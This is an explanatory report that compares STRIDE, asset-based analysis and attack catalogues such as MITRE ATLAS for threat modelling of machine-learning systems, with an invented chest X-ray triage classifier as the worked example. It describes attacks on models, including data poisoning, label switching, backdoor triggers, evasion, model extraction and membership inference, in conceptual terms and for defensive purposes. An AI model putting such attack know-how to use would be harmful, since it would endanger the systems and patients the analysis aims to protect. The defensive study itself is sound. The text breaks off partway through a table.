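# Threat modelling of machine-learning systems: STRIDE and asset analysis compared with threat catalogues

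## Threats, hazards and the parts of a machine-learning system

Threat modelling is the practice of working out how someone might attack a system, ideally before it goes into use. The practice developed in software security. Engineers now also apply it to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data and only partly from rules a programmer wrote. It produces a list of things an attacker could do, and the team then decides which ones to defend against.

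Early in a safety analysis, engineers carry out hazard identification, which lists the dangerous states a system can reach. An attack can cause some of those states, so they also need a list of possible attacks. They can build it in two ways. In system-first analysis, they start from a diagram of the system and work out what could go wrong at each part, often using STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threat categories. In catalogue lookup, they start from a published list of known attacks, such as the ATLAS knowledge base of the US research organisation MITRE, and keep the entries that apply. The two lists may differ, and nobody designs a defence against an attack that is missing from both. It therefore matters which method leaves out less, and whether the answer changes when a safety engineer uses the list.

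### From threat to harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines most of the security vocabulary in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022). An asset is anything of value to a person or organisation, including intangible things such as data or a reputation. Threat models use the word more narrowly, for anything in the system worth protecting. A threat is a potential cause of an unacceptable loss of an asset. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or an event can trigger, with harmful results. NIST counts accidents, errors and faults as threats, but the lists compared here are lists of attacks, so "threat" will mean a deliberate act.

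Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", but this definition can be hard to apply. In an example from the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, a software bug makes a device display the wrong medicine, and the patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine are all potential sources of harm, and companies regularly argue about which of them is the hazard.

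The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard-analysis method based on systems theory, avoids the dispute over the word by defining a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town, because the designers can control the release but not the wind. For a vehicle, the hazard is that it does not keep a safe distance from obstacles, and brake failure is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from causes because an analyst who lists component failures as hazards tends to overlook less obvious causes later.

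This definition suits the study of attacks because it places an attack before the hazard, alongside the faults and mistakes that could produce the same state. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, includes a case in which someone shines light of a certain colour on a stop sign and a self-driving car runs the sign. The threat is the deliberate use of the light. The vulnerability is the image model's sensitivity to a change of colour that would hardly affect a human driver. The affected asset is the model's prediction, which no longer contains a stop sign. The car therefore does not brake, and the hazard is that it enters the junction without keeping its distance from crossing traffic. Harm follows only if somebody is crossing at that moment.

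Worn brakes could put the same car in the same state without an attacker. One hazard can therefore have many causes, so a safety team doesn't need a separate hazard for each attack. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list of top-level hazards to about seven to ten. The team needs to know which attacks could cause each hazard, and to notice any attack that leads to a dangerous state not yet listed.

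The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its guidance to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), that cyber incidents may harm patients through clinical hazards such as late diagnosis or treatment. It cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Ransomware locks files, and an attacker can use it without knowing anything about machine learning.

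### What machine learning adds to the list of assets

In ordinary software a developer writes the rules, but in machine learning a training procedure infers them from data, and the developer can change them only by changing what goes into training. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) starts its analysis from this difference. If the data shape the program's logic, anyone who can alter the data can influence that logic, so the data become a kind of asset that a conventional program does not have.

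The three Intel researchers count eight types of asset in an AI system:

- inputs
- outputs
- details that accompany an output, such as a confidence score
- datasets
- model parameters
- hyperparameters, the settings that govern the model's design and training
- the criteria for validating or monitoring the model
- the results of that validation or monitoring

A web shop also has inputs and outputs, and its configuration files and test reports are at least similar to the last three items on the list. The items in the middle are the ones that are new in a machine-learning system.

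The first parts to list are the training data and their labels, which are the correct answers attached to the examples. Labels should have a separate entry because an attacker can teach the model a wrong rule by changing only the labels and leaving every image alone. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The training set is not normally deployed with the model, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the weights have partly memorised it, so an attacker can learn things about the data by studying how the model behaves.

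Confidence scores can help an attacker, although they look the most innocent of the four. A score expresses how sure the model is of its answer, and a user may well want to see it. An attacker can use it to check whether a small change to the input has moved the model closer to a different answer. Marshall and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether a model returns raw scores, which an outsider could record and use to duplicate the model. They recommend rounding the scores, arguing that most legitimate callers don't need several decimal places.

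Tampering with one of these assets also affects the next, usually less strongly. Someone with full control of the training set can influence the trained model but cannot set its weights at will. Even limited control over the data may be enough to influence the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe an attacker who can poison training while controlling only one of a dataset's two sources. The attacker never sees the other, trusted source, and any change has to look harmless enough to pass a manual inspection.

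For this reason Marshall and colleagues extend the threat model to training-data stores and the machines that host them, which a software review might skip. They advise reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised the data provider as well as the data. In their example, a company collects oil-futures data from a well-known, trusted website. An intruder breaks into that website with SQL injection, an old technique that inserts database commands into a web request. The company then trains its model on whatever data the intruder has left there, and the intruder never needs access to the company's own servers.

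Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. They cited the lack of standard ways to detect it and the common use of uncurated public data for training, but gave no count of incidents. But the same guidance cautions that attackers still find it easier to break the conventional software underneath a model than to attack the learning itself. A list of only machine-learning attacks would miss this easier route.

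### Five attacks on models

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of the field (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on the training stage from attacks on a deployed model. Poisoning and backdoors begin during training, while perturbation, model extraction and membership inference require only a trained model.

A perturbation attack, also called evasion, is a small deliberate change to an input that makes a model give a wrong output, although a person would still read the input correctly. Researchers have used black and white stickers to make a classifier misidentify road signs. The attacker need not break into anything. The model accepts the query and returns a wrong output, and Marshall and colleagues note that this result is not necessarily an access violation.

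Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, either in general or on cases the attacker has picked. At the malware-checking service VirusTotal, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family, which caused the system to misclassify that family.

A backdoor attack is poisoning that takes effect only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. The attacker usually needs access to both the training data and the inputs of the finished model.

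In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model and uses the outputs to work out its parameters or to build a copy that performs about as well. The attacker often wants the copy for a further purpose, such as developing perturbations offline, where the owner of the original sees no suspicious traffic.

Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the record was one of them. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, finding that a person's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

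Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the evasion attacks have been demonstrated only in research settings, and that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over training. The real poisoning cases they report involved systems that kept learning from public input. Real attackers can also use simpler methods than the literature suggests. In one study, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in research papers.

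### An example: the X-ray triage classifier

This report compares the methods using a simple, invented example. A hospital uses a classifier to sort incoming chest X-rays by urgency, so that the radiologist sees the most pressing ones first.

A data-flow diagram represents a system as external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. In this one, the external entities are the scanner, an outside data supplier and the radiologist. The processes are an intake service, which receives all images; a training job, which produces the model; and an inference service, which applies the model to new X-rays. The data stores are an image archive, a training set and a model store. Nine flows connect these elements.

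| Flow | From | To | What it carries | Crosses a trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanner | Intake service | New X-rays | Yes |
| 2 | Data supplier | Intake service | Older X-rays with labels | Yes |
| 3 | Intake service | Image archive | New X-rays | No |
| 4 | Intake service | Training set | Older X-rays with labels | No |
| 5 | Training set | Training job | Older X-rays with labels | No |
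| 6 | Training job | Model store | Weights | No |
| 7 | Model store | Inference service | Weights | No |
| 8 | Image archive | Inference service | New X-rays | No |
| 9 | Inference service | Radiologist | Urgency label and confidence score | No |

Patients' new X-rays and the supplier's labelled X-rays both enter through the intake service. From there, the new X-rays go to the archive and on to inference, while the labelled ones go to the training set. Nothing flows back from the radiologist, so the model does not learn from corrections. Many real systems would have such a feedback loop, which would give an attacker another way in.

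A trust boundary is a line in the diagram that data or requests cross when they pass between parties trusted to different degrees. The example has one at the supplier and one at the scanner. The supplier is another organisation, and the hospital cannot watch how it gathers or labels its images. The hospital owns the scanner, but the manufacturer maintains its software, and patients and visiting technicians pass through its room.

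The diagram has no boundary at the radiologist, whom the hospital trusts as a member of staff. An analyst could fairly object that someone who stole the radiologist's login would see every urgency label and confidence score, but leaving the boundary out keeps the example small.

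## Starting from the system: STRIDE and asset analysis

Analysts who start from the system don't need a list of known attacks. Working through the X-ray diagram, they would come to the flow of labelled images from the supplier and could ask what happens if somebody changes a label, even if they had never heard of data poisoning. The best argument for system-first analysis is that it gives analysts a chance of finding an attack that nobody has published.

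The resulting list is also specific to the system's design. The hospital's intake service receives both patients' X-rays and training images, so one weakness there could affect both. No general list of attacks has an entry for that arrangement. Every threat also has a location. From "Tampering with flow 2", an engineer knows which connection to protect, and a safety team can trace the effects from there to the radiologist's screen.

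Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that starting from the system also saves effort. A defender who works from a description of an attack has to search the product for each step of that attack, then search it again for the next one. They propose examining the product once and recording what each vulnerability would let an attacker do to each asset. The defender can then reuse that record for any number of attacks, including ones published later.

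### The STRIDE procedure

Microsoft has had written methods for threat modelling since 1999, and the early ones relied on brainstorming. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) explains that the company moved away from brainstorming because, although it might work for experts, even they could not be sure of covering everything or getting the same result twice. Microsoft also used to advise engineers to think like an attacker, which meant little to many of them. Shostack, who ran the programme, illustrates the problem by suggesting that a security expert try to think like a professional chef. The replacement, "STRIDE per element", was meant for engineers with only a little security knowledge.

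In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide the procedure into four steps. The analyst draws the system, maps its elements to threat categories, uses threat trees to find concrete threats, and documents the results.

Along with the data-flow diagram, the analyst writes down security assumptions, such as whether users have to log in or whether an attacker can listen in on a connection. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), Microsoft's explanation of the method for outside developers, gives rules for checking the diagram. Data has to come from somewhere, somebody has to read it, and it can't get from a person to a disk without a process in between. The paper's own first diagram, of a company's sales database, breaks one of these rules because data goes into the database and nobody reads it. The reader matters for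 security, even if a designer might consider the reader out of scope.

The analyst then maps each element to whichever of the six categories apply to its type. Each category violates one security property. Spoofing means pretending to be another person or program, and tampering means changing data or code without permission. Repudiation means being able to deny having done something. Information disclosure gives someone data they should not see, denial of service keeps legitimate users from a resource, and elevation of privilege gives an attacker rights they should not have.

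| Category | Property violated | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tampering | Integrity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | Availability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | No | Yes | No | No |

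According to Shostack, the table is based on an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities, drawn from a public register and Microsoft's own security reports. He does not claim that it holds everywhere. He notes as an exception that a data store holding logs is also open to repudiation, because an attacker who deletes the log can deny what they did. He also says that another organisation might want to change the table to suit its own products.

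To get from a pairing such as "tampering with a data flow" to specific attacks, the analyst uses a threat tree, a branching checklist of template threats for that pairing. The standard book on the method, published in 2006, contains 12 of these trees. The end of each branch suggests an attack, and the analyst asks whether it applies to the system.

Hernan and colleagues consulted the tree and found an attack they had missed when they discussed tampering with the flow of sales figures. The tree includes a check for protection against replay, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again. A salesperson could submit the same sales twice and win a trip to Hawaii. Replay is an old attack, but they thought even experienced people could easily overlook it.

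The analyst uses the assumptions from the first step to decide which templates apply and discards the rest. In an example from Scandariato and colleagues, a template for a man-in-the-middle attack on a secured connection is kept only if the system secures its connections.

The threat trees make STRIDE more like catalogue lookup. Microsoft can add newly discovered attacks to them. Hernan and colleagues describe the trees as a form of institutional knowledge, and also tell analysts to research known attacks on the technology they are using. So a STRIDE analyst consults a list of past attacks, but only after using the diagram to find where to look. The claim that system-first analysis needs no published attacks is therefore strongest for the mapping step, where the analyst considers only an element and a category.

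STRIDE prescribes no format for documentation. Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of how an attack would proceed and where the system could prevent or detect it. A safety team would also want an entry for the hazard the attack could cause.

### Sixty pairings for the X-ray classifier

The analyst has 60 pairings of an element with a STRIDE category to consider in the X-ray diagram: 6 from the three external entities (two categories each), 27 from the nine flows (three each), 9 from the three stores (three each), and 18 from the three processes (all six). Four of these pairings, one for each type of element, illustrate the analysis.

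Spoofing the data supplier means sending labelled X-rays to the intake service under the supplier's name. The analyst asks how the service knows who is sending. If the listed assumptions include that the supplier logs in with only a password, the analyst keeps the threat, because an attacker could steal or guess the password. The attacker's images would then enter the training set along with the genuine ones, and wrong labels could teach the classifier to rate a collapsed lung as routine. The hazard is that an urgent X-ray waits behind routine ones.

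Tampering with flow 2 means that the sender is genuine but someone changes the labels in transit. Suppose the supplier signs each delivery cryptographically, so that the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The analyst can then rule out alteration in transit, but not replay, because an old delivery still carries a valid signature. If the supplier once sent a batch with mistaken labels and later corrected it, an attacker could resend the first batch and bring the mistakes back. The hazard is the same as before, and the hospital can prevent it by numbering the deliveries and refusing any number it has already seen.

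Considering denial of service against the image archive reveals a much cruder attack. Hernan and colleagues point out that databases are easy to fill, and that full ones commonly refuse new entries or overwrite old ones. Someone with access to the scanner's connection could flood the archive with junk images. New X-rays would get no urgency label, or would disappear before the inference service had read them. An urgent case again goes unseen, and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning.

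For information disclosure at the inference service, the analyst considers whether an attacker could collect enough confidence scores to copy the model or find out whose X-rays were in the training set. The attacker would need to see the model's answers, which in this diagram go only to the radiologist, whom the hospital trusts. The analyst can discard the threat on that assumption but should record the reason, because a stolen login would make the attack possible again.

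Only two of the nine flows cross a trust boundary, and analysts disagree about whether to examine the rest. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) describes a STRIDE analysis that divided a health-care system built on a language model into eight trust zones and assumed that flows within a zone were secure. The same assumption would remove 21 of the hospital's 60 pairings, including tampering with flow 6, which carries the new weights to the model store. Hernan and colleagues recommend spending less effort on internal flows but still examining them, because the analyst may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. This seems better advice for the hospital, because an attacker who replaces the weights affects every later patient.

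Sixty pairings is a small analysis. The X-ray diagram has 18 elements, while a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150, according to Shostack. With the same mix of elements, the largest would produce 500 pairings. *TRACE* (2026), which surveys threat-modelling methods, lists this "threat explosion" among STRIDE's well-known weaknesses. A security blogger ran into it on a small scale in *Threat modeling a machine learning system* (Embrace The Red, 2020), a STRIDE analysis of a program that recognises pictures of huskies. Microsoft's modelling tool generated 96 threats, many of them repetitive. The blogger still found the list useful for catching things one might overlook, and chose nine machine-learning threats to try in practice.

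*TRACE* also lists dependence on the quality of the diagram, and the X-ray example illustrates this. The radiologist must get the images from somewhere, presumably the archive, but the diagram has no such flow. Adding it would create three more pairings, one of which is that someone alters the image the radiologist looks at. An analyst could work carefully through all 60 existing pairings and still miss that threat.

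Attacks that depend on several components are harder still to find. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that individually safe parts stay safe when combined. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports the same reservation from a STRIDE analysis of a test system for electricity grids, where the method worked well for single components but could miss threats that arise only between them. An analyst who finishes the 60 pairings has considered every element on the diagram under every category the table allows. A colleague can check this coverage, but there may still be attacks outside it.

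### Microsoft's guidance of 2019 and 2026

STRIDE dates from a time when Microsoft's products were mostly conventional software. In November 2019, Marshall and colleagues supplemented it with guidance for machine learning. They noted that security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills, so they wrote questions that both could discuss in a review. Later analysts have divided the work similarly. In *SecMLOps* (2026), which applies STRIDE to a pedestrian-detection system, an architect mapped the data flows, a data scientist identified the weaknesses specific to machine learning, and a security engineer led the sessions.

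The 2019 questions fall into three groups. One deals with poisoned data and the people who provide it. Reviewers ask who can contribute to the training set, whether they could isolate bad data, and whether they could go back to an earlier model. They also ask how they would detect wrong outputs that caused no error report. In the X-ray example, the hospital might never find out, because nothing flows back from the radiologist.

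Another group of questions covers actions that could harm customers. Reviewers ask what it would take to make a model refuse service to legitimate users, what would happen if someone copied it, and whether it is vulnerable to membership inference.

The remaining questions concern supply-chain dependencies, including data providers and ready-made models from other companies. Marshall and colleagues also include customers, because many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model. A paying customer could build a new interface on the service and use it for something harmful, so reviewers ask how quickly the provider could withdraw access.

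Most of these questions are about the system under review, but Microsoft still relied largely on a catalogue when it first extended its system-first method to machine learning. The second half of the document lists 11 attacks, each with a severity rating and a parallel in conventional security, and a list of related attacks follows each group of questions. Marshall and colleagues state that they organised the whole guidance around an attack taxonomy, Microsoft's "Failure Modes in Machine Learning". They also tell reviewers to collect news stories about attacks on similar products.

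Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) has a different emphasis from its earlier advice, telling teams to "start with assets, not attacks". These assets include users' safety, their trust in the system's outputs, the privacy of sensitive data, and the integrity of instructions and of an AI agent's actions. The paper then advises teams to map the system as it really operates, which may differ from the design documents, and to note where outside data enters and where a human has to approve an action. Microsoft observes that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components, where nobody enforces control. Element-by-element analysis is also weakest in those gaps.

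Microsoft recommends starting by mapping where untrusted data enters, deciding what the system must never do, and planning how to detect and respond to failures. Two other pieces of its advice suit a safety analysis well. The first is to model accidents, such as a user accepting a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot, as well as attacks. The second is to set priorities by impact alone, without multiplying it by likelihood, because a one-in-a-million behaviour can occur thousands of times a day in a system with enough users. Microsoft would let likelihood affect only the kind of response. Rare but severe failures might go to a human reviewer, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

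The list of things a system must never do is close to a list of hazards. Its connection to STRIDE is less clear, because "user safety" is not a store or a flow and so has no place on the diagram. Neither this guidance nor its companion, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, mentions STRIDE's six categories. The companion page does call for documenting data flows and trust boundaries, and it refers teams to the 2019 guidance and to a list of threats to AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Microsoft's current advice starts with assets but still refers people to catalogues.

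In a third publication, *Microsoft SDL* (2026), Microsoft argues that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of ordinary software, because prompts, retrieved documents and the results of other tools all end up in one place. This is a serious problem for diagrams of systems built on language models, which may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. The X-ray classifier accepts only images and returns only a label and a score, so an analyst can still draw its boundaries with some confidence.

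### Degrees of control over an asset

Once a team has listed its assets, it needs a way to describe what an attacker could do to each. In STRIDE, "tampering" covers both rewriting the whole training set and adding a few images to it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define nine narrower capabilities, each a specific degree of reading, changing or blocking an asset.

Four of them concern reading. An attacker may be able to inspect the whole asset, inspect part of it, infer something about it indirectly, or only monitor whether and how often the system uses it. Another four concern changing the asset. An attacker may be able to change it arbitrarily, change it in limited ways, influence it through a related asset, or contribute data without being able to read its existing contents. The last capability is withholding the asset from its users. A strong capability usually includes weaker ones, so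 someone who can make arbitrary changes to a dataset can also contribute to it.

In the X-ray example, an attacker inside the supplier's company can contribute to the training set and so influence the weights. The hospital can record this without knowing anything about the supplier's computers, which makes the scale useful when part of the system belongs to someone else.

### STRIDE-AI

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani combined an inventory of assets with Microsoft's six STRIDE categories. They introduced the method in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and extended it in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), also in a paper called *STRIDE-AI*, present an unrelated method of the same name that reinterprets the categories for generative AI. In their only case study, the success rate of attacks on a chatbot fell from 80% to 15% after they added defences.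 This is evidence about the defences, but it does not measure how many threats the analysis found.

Mauri and Damiani list the assets that appear at each stage of a model's life, from requirements through data collection, training and tuning to deployment and maintenance. They sort these assets into six categories and cover three in detail: data, models, and artefacts such as the hardware design.

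The analyst then examines how each asset could fail, using an established engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. This involves asking what the asset is supposed to do, what it must not do, how it could go wrong and what the customer would notice. Labelled data fails when someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or switches enough labels. Validation data, which developers use to decide when to stop training, may be more fragile, because altering a single item can make the error seem to rise and end training too early.

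Some of these failures need no attacker. For example, a dataset may represent the population badly because of how it was selected. Considering such failures is useful in hazard identification, because plain STRIDE does not cover such causes.

Each failure violates at least one security property, and each property corresponds to a STRIDE category. Mauri and Damiani had to redefine the properties to fit a machine-learning model.

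| Property | Meaning for a machine-learning system | STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Others can verify that the model produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to the information used or generated over the model's life | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model exposes only its input and output | Information disclosure |
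| Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The biggest change is to the meaning of availability. A classifier that runs all day and sorts X-rays at random would count as available in the ordinary sense, but not under the new definition.

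They also define confidentiality more exactly. Let *F* be a model trained on a training set *f*, and let *F′* be a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, which is the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer the same information about *e* as someone who observes *F′*. In the hospital's case, a person observing the classifier should learn no more about a patient than if her X-ray had never been in the training set.

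The mapping from assets to threats does not always match these definitions. STRIDE-AI assigns labelled data only authenticity and integrity, and therefore only spoofing and tampering, although its definition of confidentiality refers to a labelled training set. One of the attacks listed beside labelled data involves adding random samples until no model can learn anything, which Mauri and Damiani themselves describe as an attack on availability. Plain STRIDE would assign both information disclosure and denial of service to the hospital's training set because it is a data store. An analyst using STRIDE-AI would find disclosure under raw data and the deployed model, but could overlook the theft of the labelled set.

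Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a real system from TOREADOR, a research project funded by the European Union. The energy company Lightsource wanted to predict hardware failures at its solar plants. Sensors send readings to a data-logger card, which signs them and passes them to Lightsource's platform. From there they go to the TOREADOR platform, which trains the model and sends its predictions to a dashboard for Lightsource employees.

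The 2021 analysis lists nine assets and 26 pairings of asset and threat. Mauri and Damiani work through one asset in detail, the stream of training data, and identify spoofing and tampering as threats to it. Their threat tree for tampering has one branch for injecting false readings and another for switching the labels on real ones. They cross out the first because the logger cards sign the readings. They keep the second because the company adds the labels after the cards have signed, so the signature does not cover them.

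This result is good evidence that system-first analysis can locate a threat. An analyst would have learned from a catalogue entry on data poisoning that label switching exists, but not that the labels in this system lacked the protection the readings had. Finding that gap required following the data and noticing where the labels came in.

In 2022 Mauri and Damiani added an analysis of the trained model. An attacker with remote access could move the model's calculations from a graphics processor to an ordinary processor. This would double the response time, and the predictions would arrive out of date. Mauri and Damiani rated this threat and the two against the training data as medium risks, with average scores from 4.0 to 5.2 out of 10, though they acknowledged that such ratings are subjective.

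A single case can show that people can apply the method to an industrial system and find a specific weak point, but not how much they missed. Mauri and Damiani applied their own method and report no second analyst, no other method tried on the same system and no reference list to check against.

Another analyst might have produced a different list. None of the 26 pairings involves information disclosure. For the model's parameters and hyperparameters, the case study lists tampering and repudiation, while the general table of 2022 lists only disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege for the same types of asset. A solar company may have good reasons to worry less about secrecy than a hospital would. The method lets the expert choose which properties matter, so the result depends on the expert as well as on the inventory.

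Mauri and Damiani consider it infeasible to list every failure mode of a machine-learning system at the first attempt, and they advise analysts to keep updating the list as they learn more about the system and as researchers report new weaknesses.

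## Starting from a catalogue of known attacks

Researchers publish attacks on machine learning faster than a product team can read about them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 200 papers on such attacks in two years. Vassilev (2025), lead author of NIST's taxonomy, reports in the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that by July 2024 a search of one preprint server returned more than 11,000 published since 2021. The best argument for catalogue lookup is that specialists have already done this reading. A hospital's engineers might never think of membership inference on their own, but they will see it if their catalogue lists it.

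A catalogue also gives people common names for attacks. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) notes that Kumar and colleagues wanted developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers to share a vocabulary. Microsoft built its 2019 threat-modelling guidance on their list, and Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) used the same list in a companion guide for ranking security bugs. A tester who reports "model stealing" and a manager who decides how urgent it is can therefore look up the same description. The consultancy Thoughtworks has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat security as a box-ticking exercise (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). Using a catalogue can also become a box-ticking exercise unless teams have to give a reason for each tick.

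Another team can also repeat a catalogue lookup. Two analysts who draw the hospital's system differently will get different STRIDE pairings, but if they use the same release of a catalogue, they will at least consider the same attacks. They may disagree about whether an attack applies, but they can identify which entry they disagree about.

The record also includes the attacks the analyst rejected. If a list of threats leaves out membership inference, an auditor can't tell whether the analyst ruled it out or had never heard of it. A written rejection shows that the analyst considered the attack, and it also helps when the system changes. If the hospital later lets outside doctors query the classifier, someone can search the record for every attack rejected because outsiders had no access.

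### What the catalogues contain

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* is an early and very short catalogue. It lists 11 attacks:

- perturbation
- data poisoning
- model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's answers
- membership inference
- model stealing, another name for model extraction
- reprogramming a model to do a task its owner never intended
- adversarial examples in the physical world, such as the light on the stop sign
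- recovery of training data by a malicious provider of machine-learning services
- attacks on the supply chain
- backdoors
- exploitation of ordinary software that the system depends on

According to the blog Shostack + Friends, one column of the list records whether each attack violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. The list also includes six failures that need no attacker. For example, a classifier may fail on tilted or noisy images, or its developers may never have tested it in realistic conditions. In the X-ray system, a badly positioned patient could cause the first failure, which could delay an urgent case as long as an attack would.

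*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* compares the 11 attacks to entries in CWE, a public list of types of software weakness. Such an entry describes what can go wrong in general, so the analyst still has to find out whether a particular product has the flaw.

MITRE ATLAS is much larger and is organised by the stages of an attack. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at that stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it. Of the 16 tactics, 14 come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

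A typical entry describes how an attacker copies a private model. In the version reproduced by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its answers as labels to train a second model offline. The entry links to another technique, gaining access to the model's query interface, which the attacker must do first.

ATLAS also has case studies that show several techniques in sequence. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes one from 2020 in which Microsoft's own testers attacked a model that allocated cloud resources. They queried it until they could build a copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Another case, which MITRE cites in a fact sheet, was an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition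 system, with losses of over $77 million.

According to the description in Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE selects entries from attacks seen in the real world and from realistic demonstrations by security teams, so the number of case studies is not a count of real attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means that someone has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A hospital with little time could leave those techniques until last, although a safety team might hesitate if the possible harm were severe.

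ATLAS has more than tripled in size since MITRE (2021) recorded its contents at launch. The latest technique counts below come from *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, which the security company Expel updated in August 2026, and the latest case-study count comes from CyberDefenders' guide to the May release.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
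| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| Mid-2026 | 101 | 77 | 57 |

The training organisation EC-Council also counts 35 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025.

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, groups attacks mainly by what they violate. Attacks may make a model unavailable, corrupt its outputs or expose private information. The taxonomy also has groups for misuse and supply-chain attacks. The index in the March 2025 edition lists 23 numbered attacks. Fifteen concern predictive systems such as the X-ray classifier, and the other eight concern only systems that generate text or images.

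These numbers depend partly on how NIST sorts the attacks, so a catalogue with more entries doesn't necessarily cover more attacks. For example, model poisoning, in which an attacker alters the model itself, has three separate numbers because it can affect availability, integrity or the supply chain.

Vassilev and colleagues compiled the taxonomy from a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. NIST says it covers the "most widely studied and effective attacks", so it may deliberately leave out obscure ones. Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that it is exhaustive. The March 2025 edition is still the latest final version, but NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, with a new index of attacks on AI agents. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December.

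The OWASP AI Exchange, an online security guide, also lists threats to AI systems, as does a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) combined both with ATLAS in a software tool called ThreatFinderAI. To give the three sources a common structure, they classified threats by the type of asset an attack affects and the stage of the system's life at which it occurs. They turned the detailed asset inventory in ENISA's report into a library of 72 diagram symbols.

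A hospital could use this structure to narrow its search, for instance by taking the entries on training data and checking them with the people who deal with the supplier. ATLAS's tactics are more helpful to a security team that wants to know how an intruder would get from a stolen password to the model.

### Looking up five attacks for the X-ray classifier

To decide whether a catalogued attack applies, the analyst lists its preconditions, which are what an attacker would need for it to work, and checks each one against the system. If any precondition is missing, the analyst rejects the entry. The analyst then records "applies" or "does not apply", with the reason.

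Some catalogue entries include a precondition, as ATLAS does for copying a model. Microsoft's 11 entries have no separate field for it, so the analyst must infer it from the description. Vassilev's talk provides a checklist for this. An attacker may control the training set, the model or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model, from everything to almost nothing.

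The table below applies five entries from the 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues to the hospital's system.

| Entry | What the attacker needs | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A way to change an X-ray before the classifier reads it | Applies | Outsiders maintain the scanner's software and enter its room |
| Targeted data poisoning | A way to add or change training examples | Applies | The labelled X-rays come from another organisation |
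| Attack on the supply chain | A ready-made model that the hospital builds on | Applies | Training starts from a public image model |
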